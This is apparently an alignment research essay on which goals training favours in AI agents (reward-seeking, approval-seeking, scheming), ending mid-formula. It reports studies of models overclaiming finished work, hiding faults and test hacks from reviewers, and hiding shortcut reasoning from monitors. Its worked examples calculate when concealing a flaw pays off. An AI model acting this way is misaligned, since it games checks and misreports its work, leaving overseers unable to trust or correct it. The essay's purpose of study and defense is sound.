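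"Reward over all time" is the clearest case of a misleading name. Suppose an honest test offers a model 50 units of reward for sabotaging the billing program, and the developers will retire any model that accepts. A model that refuses expects another 1,000 tasks at 1.4 units each. A model that wants reward on this episode accepts because 50 is more than 1.4, while one that wants reward over all time refuses because it expects 1,400 from the later tasks. Its refusal looks like that of a schemer that wants to be deployed so it can make paperclips. Carlsmith doesn't count this model as a reward-on-the-episode seeker, and he classifies it as a schemer if it starts pursuing reward in training to gain power later.

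Unlike some other schemers, a model that wants reward has a goal that developers could bargain with if they knew about it. If an offer of 50 units of reward failed, an offer of 2,000 might succeed, whereas developers might have nothing that a paperclip-making model wants. But they would lose this advantage if the reward-seeking model expected to control its own rewards one day, because it could then hope for far more than any developer would offer.

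A long span isn't always a sign of a bad goal, either. The developers presumably want correct bills next quarter, and a model that shared this aim would care about events well outside its episode.

### Which ordering to use

Predicting whether training will strengthen a goal requires knowing the goal's causal position and having some idea of what the model can do. Manipulability matters more for deciding which permissions to remove and which graders to improve. The span of time a goal covers is the relevant property for developers judging whether a model would hide its abilities, turn down an honest test or cover for another copy.

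A goal's place in any of the orderings may also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the causal graph leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motivations, and ideas that spread between AIs.

The span may be especially likely to change in this way. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to have an advantage when a model reflects on a mixture of motives, because wanting reward now gives the model little reason to preserve that desire for the future. Even before any such change, a small long-term motive could matter a great deal. In an honest test, the large immediate reward would probably outweigh that motive, so the model would accept the reward and look like an ordinary short-term reward-seeker. But the model might lose almost no reward by planting a weakness in the company's code for a later AI to use,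 so even a small long-term motive could be enough to make it do so.

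## The approval of an evaluator as a goal

A model whose goal is approval aims to have its work judged favourably. It can do the work well or make poor work look good, and its choice depends on whose approval it seeks and what that evaluator can see. Some forms of this goal therefore lead a model to report its mistakes, and others to hide them.

### Four kinds of approval and one hidden flaw

Suppose the billing agent has repaired the double charge and then notices a rarer fault in its own repair. If a payment provider's confirmation goes missing, the program charges the customer again. No test covers this, and the agent can't fix it without access to the provider's systems. It can mention the fault in its report or leave it out.

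An agent that wants *the verdict this reviewer will give* has to guess whether the reviewer will notice. Suppose the reviewer approves 60 percent of reports that admit such a fault, 90 percent of those where no fault comes to light, and 10 percent of those where the reviewer discovers a fault that the agent left out. If the chance of discovery is *p*, silence earns approval with probability

0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*,

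which is more than 0.6 whenever *p* is below 0.375. The agent therefore keeps quiet with a hurried reviewer and owns up to a careful one. It also has a reason to make *p* smaller, for instance by burying the retry code in a large and tidy rewrite.

An agent that wants *the verdict a reward model predicts* can ignore the chance of discovery. The reward model's only input is the report, and it scores a confident report 0.9 and a cautious one 0.6 whether or not anyone ever finds the fault. This agent leaves the fault out of the report but has no reason to disguise the code, since the code doesn't affect the score. Researchers have deliberately trained models to pursue high scores from a reward model in this way.

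A third agent wants *the verdict a well-informed reviewer would give on reflection*. Such a reviewer would already know about the fault, so the agent gains nothing by staying silent, and the reviewer would presumably think worse of an agent that concealed it. This agent reports the fault and asks for the access it needs. But its honesty depends on how it imagines the reviewer. If it imagines someone who knows everything about the code but considers lost confirmations too rare to matter, it may not mention them.

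The last agent wants only that its work never be judged inadequate. It doesn't value praise, so it has no reason to do more than passable work. Its best move may be to include a bland line near the end of the report saying that retries merit future attention. That line is unlikely to cause a rejection, but the agent can point to it if customers complain. If the agent had not yet noticed the fault, it would have had a reason to avoid any test that might reveal one. Because a complaint could arrive next year, the agent still has a reason to protect itself from blame after the reviewer has approved its work.

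### Sycophants and schemers

Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) compares training a powerful model to being an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by interviews and work trials. Three kinds of applicant can do well in the interview. Saints want to help, sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions, and schemers want the company's money and power for their own purposes.

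Cotra uses "sycophant" for a model that pursues human approval single-mindedly and literally, which is broader than the usual sense of telling users what they want to hear. For example, a sycophantic financial adviser might put its clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and a sycophantic journalist might fabricate video interviews to support a popular story.

Cotra's example of a schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to want that knowledge for its own sake. Later it realises that its developers would train this curiosity away if they noticed it, so it designs drugs as helpfully as it can until nobody can stop it from building particle colliders to learn more physics.

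A sycophant and a schemer might both leave the retry fault out of the report. But the sycophant's goal requires its work to keep looking good to people, whereas the schemer's goal requires this only while people control it. Developers could also reward a sycophant for exposing other models' misbehaviour, and Cotra reports that optimists expect sycophants to help catch schemers this way. Pessimists reply that most models will be schemers, which don't have approval as a goal.

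Developers will sometimes discover a sycophant's trick and penalise it. Cotra thinks the penalty might turn the model into a saint or teach it to hide its tricks, and doubts that anyone could tell which had happened. The reviewer example suggests that harsher penalties alone wouldn't change much. Even if the reviewer rejected every report with a concealed fault instead of 90 percent of them, silence would still be the better choice for any *p* below one third.

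More careful reviewers would raise *p*, but Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) argues that they would not remove the incentive. Cotra imagines a very capable model that "plays the training game", meaning it makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregards its developers' intentions whenever they conflict with reward. If the developers hire more thoughtful raters, the model earns the most reward by misleading them wherever they are still mistaken. Honesty can at best earn the same reward, and only if training never includes a situation where the model can tell that dishonesty would earn more.

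That argument assumes the model judges its raters accurately. Suppose the billing agent thinks its reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding the fault when the real chance is 50 percent. It keeps quiet and wins approval half the time, but would have won it 60 percent of the time by admitting the fault. Training can therefore favour honesty over clumsy deception even when perfect deception would score higher. This is less reassuring for the kind of model Cotra has in mind, which understands its raters' psychology better than they do.

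Carlsmith reports that Hubinger also regards the sycophant as a leading candidate. Hubinger thinks the most plausible form of reward-maximiser is a model with a pointer to human approval, meaning that it uses its own concept of human approval to pick out what it wants. The comparison that matters to him is between this sycophant and the schemer. He leaves the saint out of most of his presentations because including it would require a separate argument about how simple the intended goal is for training to find.

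Carlsmith objects that the more natural target is whatever people are approving of, but this objection concerns what to call the target of training and doesn't refute Hubinger's forecast. Which goal training produces is partly an empirical question. The billing agent earns the same reward whether it wants approval or good code, except when its reviewer makes a mistake, and each mistake favours an agent that wants approval. If mistakes are rare, the result may depend more on which of the two concepts the network already uses to guide its actions.

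### Apparent success in current models

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He calls this apparent-success-seeking, which means acting so that the work looks successful, possibly at the expense of actual success.

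In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. In another case, a script for setting up new computers printed errors, but the model reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked, it became clear that the model had seen the errors.

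Greenblatt tried to prevent early stopping by letting the model exit only after it had printed a sentence promising that the task was complete. It sometimes printed the sentence when the task was incomplete, and it also cited time constraints that did not exist. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished but cheated more, though by then Greenblatt had started giving his models harder work. On some kinds of task, it cheated well over half the time.

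These problems were worst on tasks that were very difficult, very large or hard to check with a program. Greenblatt often ran the models for long periods without supervision, and he expects the behaviour to be much less common when a person works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Having other copies of the model review the work helped, but a reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told it to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated could get better reviews despite accomplishing less.

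Greenblatt thinks the behaviour resembles reward-seeking, except that the models pursue apparent success instead of reward. But he thinks much of it comes from a "kludge" of motivations that each did well in training. He suggests different causes for different failures, which fits this view. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps because training had cut off longer attempts and marked them as failures. The models avoided testing whole programs from end to end, perhaps because failed tests had coincided with low reward. Their reluctance to delete useless work may have been partly sensible caution.

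When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't. A model that cared only about looking successful would have had a motive to deny this, so the admissions fit a mixture of aims better than a single one.

One reader replied to Greenblatt's post that he had understated the case for a coherent aim. The reader argued that everything Greenblatt describes fits a model trying as hard as it can to do what training would have rewarded, whether it wants reward itself or wants to produce work that looks convincing. The model's quick admissions don't refute this, since training may also have rewarded truthful answers to direct questions. They are evidence against the model wanting never to be judged inadequate, although the buried caveats and avoided tests look much like the behavior of a model with that goal.

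A reader who works at an AI company made the opposite objection, that the post neglected how much had gone right. The reader said that current models don't study their training process to score well, don't scheme, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but only partly accepted the claim about studying the training process, because some OpenAI models, at least in the past, had thought about their grader fairly consistently and tried to perform well for it.

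Other readers thought many of the failures had as much to do with ability as with motive. Greenblatt himself had said he often couldn't tell which was responsible. If a model doesn't understand that its new dataset gives away the answers, its silence about the problem is an innocent mistake. Lack of understanding is a less likely explanation when the model points out the problem as soon as someone asks, though it may not have looked until then.

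The forum editors' notice recommending the post gives a simpler explanation of the problem. Training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. When it can't, both earn the same reward, and looking successful usually takes less work. This explains why the problem is worst on tasks that are hard to check, and it would apply whether the model had one aim or many.

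### Attempts to measure the gap

Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that it would virtually disappear. These estimates were for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus. Five months later, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured one part of the problem in newer models.

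They gave 12 models five jobs that each involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of proofs. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers then compared each model's final report with the record of what it had opened. They leniently counted a file as touched if the model had seen even one line unique to it.

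In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file untouched. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, the model explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5 percent, it didn't mention the gap in its report, although the prompt had asked how it had scoped its review. The combined rate of misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. When they skipped part of the work, more capable models were about as likely to mislead as less capable ones in the same family.

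Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Models that had touched every file missed 32.4 percent of them, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent, and those that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8 percent. A false claim therefore isn't a sign of an unusually poor review, but it does harm because the user has no warning that defects may remain.

An advantage of this method is that it requires no guess about intent, but that also means it can't identify a goal. Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports because they couldn't check what the model had done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished finishing the work from reporting that it was finished. The remedy for the first problem is graders that inspect the whole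 record, and the remedy for the second is harder training tasks.

After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs. There is no version without such training to compare them with, so nobody can say how much it helped. The benchmark is also narrow. Its makers refined the five jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, tangled sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages describe demanding reviews rather than agents' work in general.

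A model controlling a robot can report its actions accurately and still be wrong about the result. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models wrote code to control a robot and judged from camera images and sensor readings whether they had succeeded, while a separate program checked the outcome. Each system made 75 attempts. One based on Astra claimed success on 15.0 percent of its failed attempts, or 3 of 20. Two based on Claude Opus did so on 34.2 and 26.8 percent of theirs. These rates combine overselling with honest mistakes, such as misreading a blurry image.

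What the evaluator can see also makes a large difference. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one AI judged whether another's successive edits were improvements. When the judge couldn't see the measure of success, its rate of false progress was 0.44. On another task, where it could see the specification, the rate was zero. The comparison is imperfect because most of the edits wrongly accepted on the first task did damage, while the useless edits on the second were harmless polishing. Better information also helps only if the evaluator uses it, and an agent that judged its own work accepted every edit even when it could see the specification.

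### Building agents directed by approval

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that developers deliberately build agents around the desire for approval, although that desire looks like a defect in these cases. His agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

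An approval-directed agent differs from one that wants high ratings. Suppose the billing agent's reviewer would rate a plain report 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, but flattery puts the reviewer in a generous mood that adds 0.2 to every rating. An agent that wants a high rating flatters, because that gets it 0.7 instead of 0.6. An approval-directed agent compares the two reports with the reviewer in the same mood. The ratings are 0.6 and 0.5 before any flattery and 0.8 and 0.7 after it, so the agent chooses the plain report either way. This protection can fail if the agent expects to seize control of the ratings, since it may then predict that the seizure will be rated highly.

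Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and knows that Hugh will have found out whether it is safe before rating his choice. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Suppose Hugh instead gives a detour 1 when the bridge is unsafe and 0.995 when it is safe, because the detour is only a little slower. The detour's expected rating is then just over 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

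Christiano argued that such an agent would fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur works half-heartedly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its makers and hide that it is doing so. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on plans that look good to both of them. In chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if he could find better ones.

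Steven Byrnes defends the idea behind approval-directed agents in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), though he rejects Christiano's methods for building them. Following Abram Demski, he compares them to agents that judge future states by their current reward function and so gain nothing by rewriting that function. If the overseer judges each plan by what he wants now, a plan to brainwash him scores badly, even if he would be pleased afterwards.

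Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. Someone who admires an honest mentor may take pride in being honest, and would not trick the mentor into believing they are honest even with no risk of discovery, because they imagine the mentor's disapproval as soon as they consider the plan. This is close to wanting the approval of a well-informed reviewer.

He sees two unsolved problems. No human can inspect the billions of plans that an AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may judge plans differently from the real person. The substitute is also limited by what the overseer understands, so it could not evaluate a step in a future technology the overseer has never heard of. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, a reader added that if imagined approval gradually diverges from what is good, no feedback exists to correct it. Byrnes answered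 that he had no plan for alignment to offer, only an example of something brains can do.

### Training on approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned part of Christiano's idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose actions with a high return, which includes discounted later rewards. At each step *i*, MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment to the immediate one:

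*r*ᵢ(immediate) + *r*ᵢ(approval).

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The model can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can predict that they will.

Suppose the billing agent writes its own tests and then code that has to pass them. The overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.8. The code then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against easy ones. Without discounting, ordinary training favours easy tests, because their total reward is 1.8, against 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA favours thorough tests, because only the overseer's score for the tests counts at the first step. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a small Gemini model on a similar task, ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too simple. The model trained with MONA earned less reward,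 but its programs did better on held-out tests.

They designed their loan application experiment so that a forbidden fact, the applicant's nationality, was useful. The model first rewrote an application without the nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality 100 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

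In all five runs of ordinary training, the penalties fell below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the model made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe applicants from one country more favourably than identical applicants from another, and to read its own tone at the second step. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA models did about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference to them.

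The protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the researchers used the outcome as the approval for the rewrite. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, this time to steer the frozen copy. So the overseer has to judge beforehand whether an action seems good, contrary to the usual advice to check an agent's work by its results.

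MONA also doesn't prevent deception that takes only one step. Leaving the retry fault out of a report is a single action, and if the overseer prefers confident reports, MONA rewards it just as ordinary training does. The same goes for code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence whoever gives approval now. The hope is that developers can catch single steps more easily than long plans, but they must choose steps small enough to evaluate well. A model trained this way could still pursue longer schemes for reasons it acquired elsewhere, such as a character its developers gave it.

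The main drawback is lost ability. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a model trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method for much more capable systems, whose plans people may no longer understand well enough to tell a brilliant move from a harmful one. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

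## Which goals earn the most reward in training

MONA changes the reward a model earns at each step, but graders' mistakes favour some goals over others under any training method. A goal's *fitness* is how strongly the behaviour it produces causes training and selection to keep and strengthen that goal. As long as behaviour affects selection only through reward, we can compare the fitness of goals by adding up the reward each would earn.

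### One hundred tasks with flawed graders

In this invented example, a coding agent attempts 100 tasks. For each task, it earns 1 if its code passes the tests, plus 0.2 times a reward model's score for its report. On 10 tasks the tests are wrong, so correct code fails and only code that special-cases the tests passes. On 20 tasks the agent's work has a gap that the tests don't cover, like the billing agent's retry fault. A report that admits the gap scores 0.7, and every other report scores 0.9.

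Five equally capable agents differ only in their goals. Each writes correct code and candid reports unless its goal gives it a reason not to. The agent that wants the intended outcome passes the tests on 90 tasks and admits all 20 gaps, so it earns

90 + 0.2 × (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.7) = 107.2.

An agent that wants approval of its reports hides the gaps but still fails the 10 wrong tests. An agent that wants to pass the tests writes the special cases but has no reason to hide anything. An agent that wants reward writes the special cases and hides the gaps, and so does an agent with two separate motives, to pass tests and to polish reports.

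| Goal | Total reward | Total after developers repair the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | 107.2 | 117.2 |
| Approval of the report | 108.0 | 118.0 |
| Passing the tests | 117.2 | 117.2 |
| Reward | 118.0 | 118.0 |
| Passing tests and polishing reports | 118.0 | 118.0 |

The intended goal earns 10.8 less reward than the maximum. Wanting to pass the tests recovers 10 of that, or 93 percent, and wanting approval recovers only 0.8, although both goals are one step from the reward in the causal graph. A goal's fitness therefore depends on how much of the available reward it accounts for, not only on how close it is to the reward.

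Once the developers repair the tests, an agent earns no extra reward by caring about the tests instead of the customers. An agent can now earn more than one with the intended goal only by hiding gaps in the report, and an agent that wants approval earns as much as one that wants reward. The total pressure away from the intended goal has fallen from 10.8 to 0.8, but all of the remaining pressure is towards concealment.

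The effect of a difference of 0.8 depends on the algorithm. If two of four attempts at a task admit a gap and all four pass the tests, the rewards are 1.14 and 1.18, and the advantages are −0.02 and +0.02. On a task with a wrong test, the advantages could be −0.5 and +0.5. But many versions of the group-average method divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If nothing else varies within the group, both pairs of advantages become −1 and +1, and a slightly better report has as much effect as passing the tests.

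Training can also reinforce only behaviour that the model tries. If all four attempts admit the gap and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't push the model towards hiding the gap, even though hiding it would have earned more. A model might also try a crude special case early on, lose reward because a monitor catches it, and never try a subtler one that would have succeeded. The totals therefore show which goals training would favour if the model tried the relevant behaviour, and a model can finish training with much less than the maximum reward.

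### Mixtures that earn as much as reward-seeking

The agent with two motives earns 118.0 without any concept of reward. Its motives cover everything the graders in this example measure, so more training on the same tasks doesn't put it at a disadvantage to an agent that wants reward. A schemer that does what the graders reward would also earn 118.0.

New kinds of grading can break the tie between the mixture and the reward-seeker. If the developers add 0.1 to the reward for each short program, an agent that wants reward and knows about the change can earn up to 10 more across the 100 tasks. The mixture earns the bonus only when its programs happen to be short. Training could add a third motive to the mixture, but if the model also has some general interest in reward, that interest already gives it a reason to write short programs, so training strengthens the interest too. Training with many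 varied graders therefore favours a general goal. If a company grades everything with one reward model and some test suites, the model being trained may need only one motive for the reward model and one for the test suites.

When goals earn equal reward, something else must determine which one the model learns. A habit of writing special cases may take less reasoning than working out what the grader rewards, which favours the mixture if developers penalise long reasoning. One goal may take fewer of the network's parameters to represent than several. The intended goal may have an advantage because developers describe it to the model at length and because pretraining text contains many people who try to do their jobs well. Its reward shortfall of 10.8, about 9 percent of the maximum, counts against it but doesn't rule it out.

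### What happens when developers discard bad models

An agent that earns the most reward in training may still fail the developers' inspection before deployment.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers have 100 candidate models. Sixty openly write special cases, 30 have the intended goal, and 10 misbehave only when they predict they won't be caught. The inspection catches 54 of the 60 and none of the others, and the developers discard those 54. Of the 46 models left, 65 percent have the intended goal, up from 30 percent, and 22 percent hide their misbehaviour, up from 10 percent. There are still three models with the intended goal for every one that hides its misbehaviour, because the inspection doesn't distinguish between them.

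The result is worse if the developers retrain the 54 offenders until they pass. If half of these acquire the intended goal and half learn to hide, 57 models have the intended goal and 37 hide, a ratio of about three to two. Real developers make many smaller decisions about data and methods after seeing how a model behaves, instead of choosing among 100 finished models, but the effect can be similar.

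Redwood Research warns that selecting against models that accept the offers in honest tests could leave influence-seekers and schemers, which have reason to refuse them. Training too directly on such tests might also teach a reward-seeker that the offers are not honest.

Developers can keep some evaluations out of training so that they continue to reveal problems. But if training keeps producing misaligned models, these evaluations will just keep detecting the misalignment. According to Redwood Research, developers would then have to deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.

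### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Over the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, measured by how often it used words related to hacking. The share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

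Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 percent more common. If hacks increased by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which could have come from ordinary training with weak graders. The run was also small and wasn't part of training any production model.

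The incident doesn't show that the model wanted to deceive anyone, because the penalty could have made certain words less probable even in a model with no idea that anyone was reading them. It also doesn't show which goal, if any, led to the shortcuts. A habit of writing special cases, a desire for the tests to pass and a desire for reward could all persist after a penalty on talking about them. Researchers could investigate further by convincing the model that nobody will grade its reasoning. The model might then discuss its shortcuts again if it had kept quiet to avoid the penalty, but probably would not if it had simply lost the habit of mentioning them.

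### When learned hacking spreads to other behaviour

Reward totals also don't explain behaviour that training never rewarded. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used reinforcement learning in a realistic setting based on Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to exploit their graders also became misaligned on other tasks. This is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misbehaviour. In an earlier example, models trained to write insecure code also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

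Giving dangerous medical advice doesn't help a model pass coding tests. If a model that learns to cheat on those tests also starts giving such advice, the most likely explanation is that pretraining has already linked different kinds of bad behaviour, since text about people who cheat often describes them doing other bad things. An update that makes cheating more likely may then also strengthen the other traits of a character who cheats. So two agents can write the same special cases for the same reward but behave very differently elsewhere, if one regards the special cases as part of the job and the other regards them as cheating.

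MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tasks. Training on chats rewards good behaviour in chats, and it may do little to change a motive that is active only during coding.

Dubiński and colleagues found a stronger version of this in models that learned by copying example answers. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, so it would have passed an inspection that used only those. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent.

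### Making the instruction agree with the reward

If developers can't repair a grader, they can change what they tell the model to do. Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Wichers and colleagues and the other by Tan and colleagues, proposed training the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing the instruction at deployment. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents this as an alternative to better oversight, which can be difficult or expensive.

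In the 100-task example, the developers could add a line telling the agent to make every test pass, even if the test is wrong, and to leave any gaps out of its report. An agent that wants to carry out the task as written would then earn 118.0, the same as an agent that wants reward, so training would not tend to change its goal. In deployment, without the extra line, it would go back to writing correct code and admitting gaps. Redwood Research suggests that this technique, called inoculation prompting, can bring aligned motivations close to maximal fitness.

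Only the agent that follows instructions benefits. An agent that cares about customers still has a reason to write correct code, even though doing so loses 10 points, unless it realises that the training tasks have no customers. The extra line removes the advantage that reward-seeking had but doesn't penalise it.

Inoculation prompting often works well. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models learned arithmetic tasks where they could alter the program that checked their answers. They hacked nearly every task when given an inoculation prompt, but almost never did so without it. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a strong prompt cut emergent misalignment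 from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models, a larger reduction than with placebo prompts.

These results leave open whether the technique works by keeping the model obedient. In a discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the original project says this was the team's first theory but now doubts it. This person argues that the prompt makes the model behave even worse than the training examples, so learning from them doesn't require strengthening a "reward hacking persona". MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the prompt breaks a link the model learned in pretraining between hacking and other misbehaviour.

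The training method also seems to matter. Wichers and colleagues needed very specific instructions, such as telling the model to write code that works only on the given test case, while Anthropic found that general instructions worked in reinforcement learning. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen suggests that this is because in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts after reading the instruction. If a well-behaved model then hacks the tests, it probably does so because of the instruction, and the update strengthens the connection between the instruction and the hacking.

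Developers could instead collect attempts under an ordinary prompt and add the instruction only when they compute the update. Any hack in those attempts arose without the instruction, so the update may be less likely to make hacking depend on it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits one result from MacDiarmid and colleagues. When they rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and trained a model to copy the attempts, misalignment persisted, especially in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

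### Where inoculation prompting falls short

An inoculated model may have learned the bad behaviour but connected it only to certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated while learning to write insecure code behaved well by default, but that a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. A prompt that only mentioned writing code also brought it back to some degree.

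That might only mean that the models follow instructions, including bad ones. Results from Dubiński and colleagues are harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that tended to give it the persona of Hitler, and inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with no instruction, nine of the ten inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, whereas training without inoculation led to the claim 31 percent of the time. When tested with the training instruction, the nine made the claim nearly 100 percent of the time. Some also made it when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that followed instructions would not have done so, so these models seem to have been responding to words they had seen in training.

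Misalignment spread less to unrelated questions when models trained on their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When it later received the same instruction with unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of them if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. Harmless or opposite versions of the instruction no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem in another model. The study did not test reinforcement learning itself, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains there.

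Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show why a simple comparison between training and deployment can mislead. They replicated seven earlier experiments and found that training with irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes suppressed what a model had learned once those instructions were removed. Inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted behaviour too. Using thousands of rewordings instead of one fixed prompt usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most experiments it also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour. They used small models and only one training run per result, and they couldn't say how much of inoculation's benefit comes from this effect.

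A reply to Mallen's post describes a starker case, in which the researcher Alex Cloud trained a model to behave badly only when an inoculation prompt was present. With the prompt, the model was more misaligned than if it had been trained on the same bad examples without the prompt, and a random string of characters worked about as well as a meaningful instruction. The reply calls this "fake" inoculation because the prompt acts as a switch between two kinds of behaviour.

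Developers also have to know what behaviour to ask for. If they knew which 10 of the 100 tests were wrong, they could repair them, so the technique is most useful when a general instruction is enough. The model also has to follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the prompts often failed to produce the intended bad behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. This matters because Wichers and colleagues had found that prompts tend to inoculate better when they produce the behaviour more strongly.

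Suppressing a bad behaviour also doesn't teach the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on false claims about mathematics. A good answer had to reject the claim and give the correct result, but inoculation rarely produced such answers. Similarly, an agent that no longer writes overconfident reports may not have learned to look for gaps.

In preliminary experiments on reward hacking by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation also seemed less effective after more training steps, perhaps because training overrode the model's original understanding of the instruction. The reward does little to prevent this, because if every training prompt asks for hacking, a model that hacks because of the instruction earns the same reward as one that would hack anyway. Wichers and colleagues suggest mixing in examples that improve general instruction-following, so that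 the model continues to treat the instruction as a request it might not have received.

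## How reasoning about the grader spreads during training

Adding up rewards shows which goals training would favour in models that already have them, but not how a model that almost never thinks about its grader could come to do so habitually. *Physics of RL* addresses the second question with a toy model in which reasoning about the grader competes with ordinary skill. It hypothesises that more varied training makes such reasoning more likely to win.

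### The toy model

The toy model sorts rollouts into two kinds. In one, the agent reasons about how the grader will score its work and acts on its conclusion. In the other, it relies on skills that suit the task at hand, such as knowing how the billing program stores payments. In a single training environment, meaning one kind of task with its grader, the expected reward is

*R* = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*,

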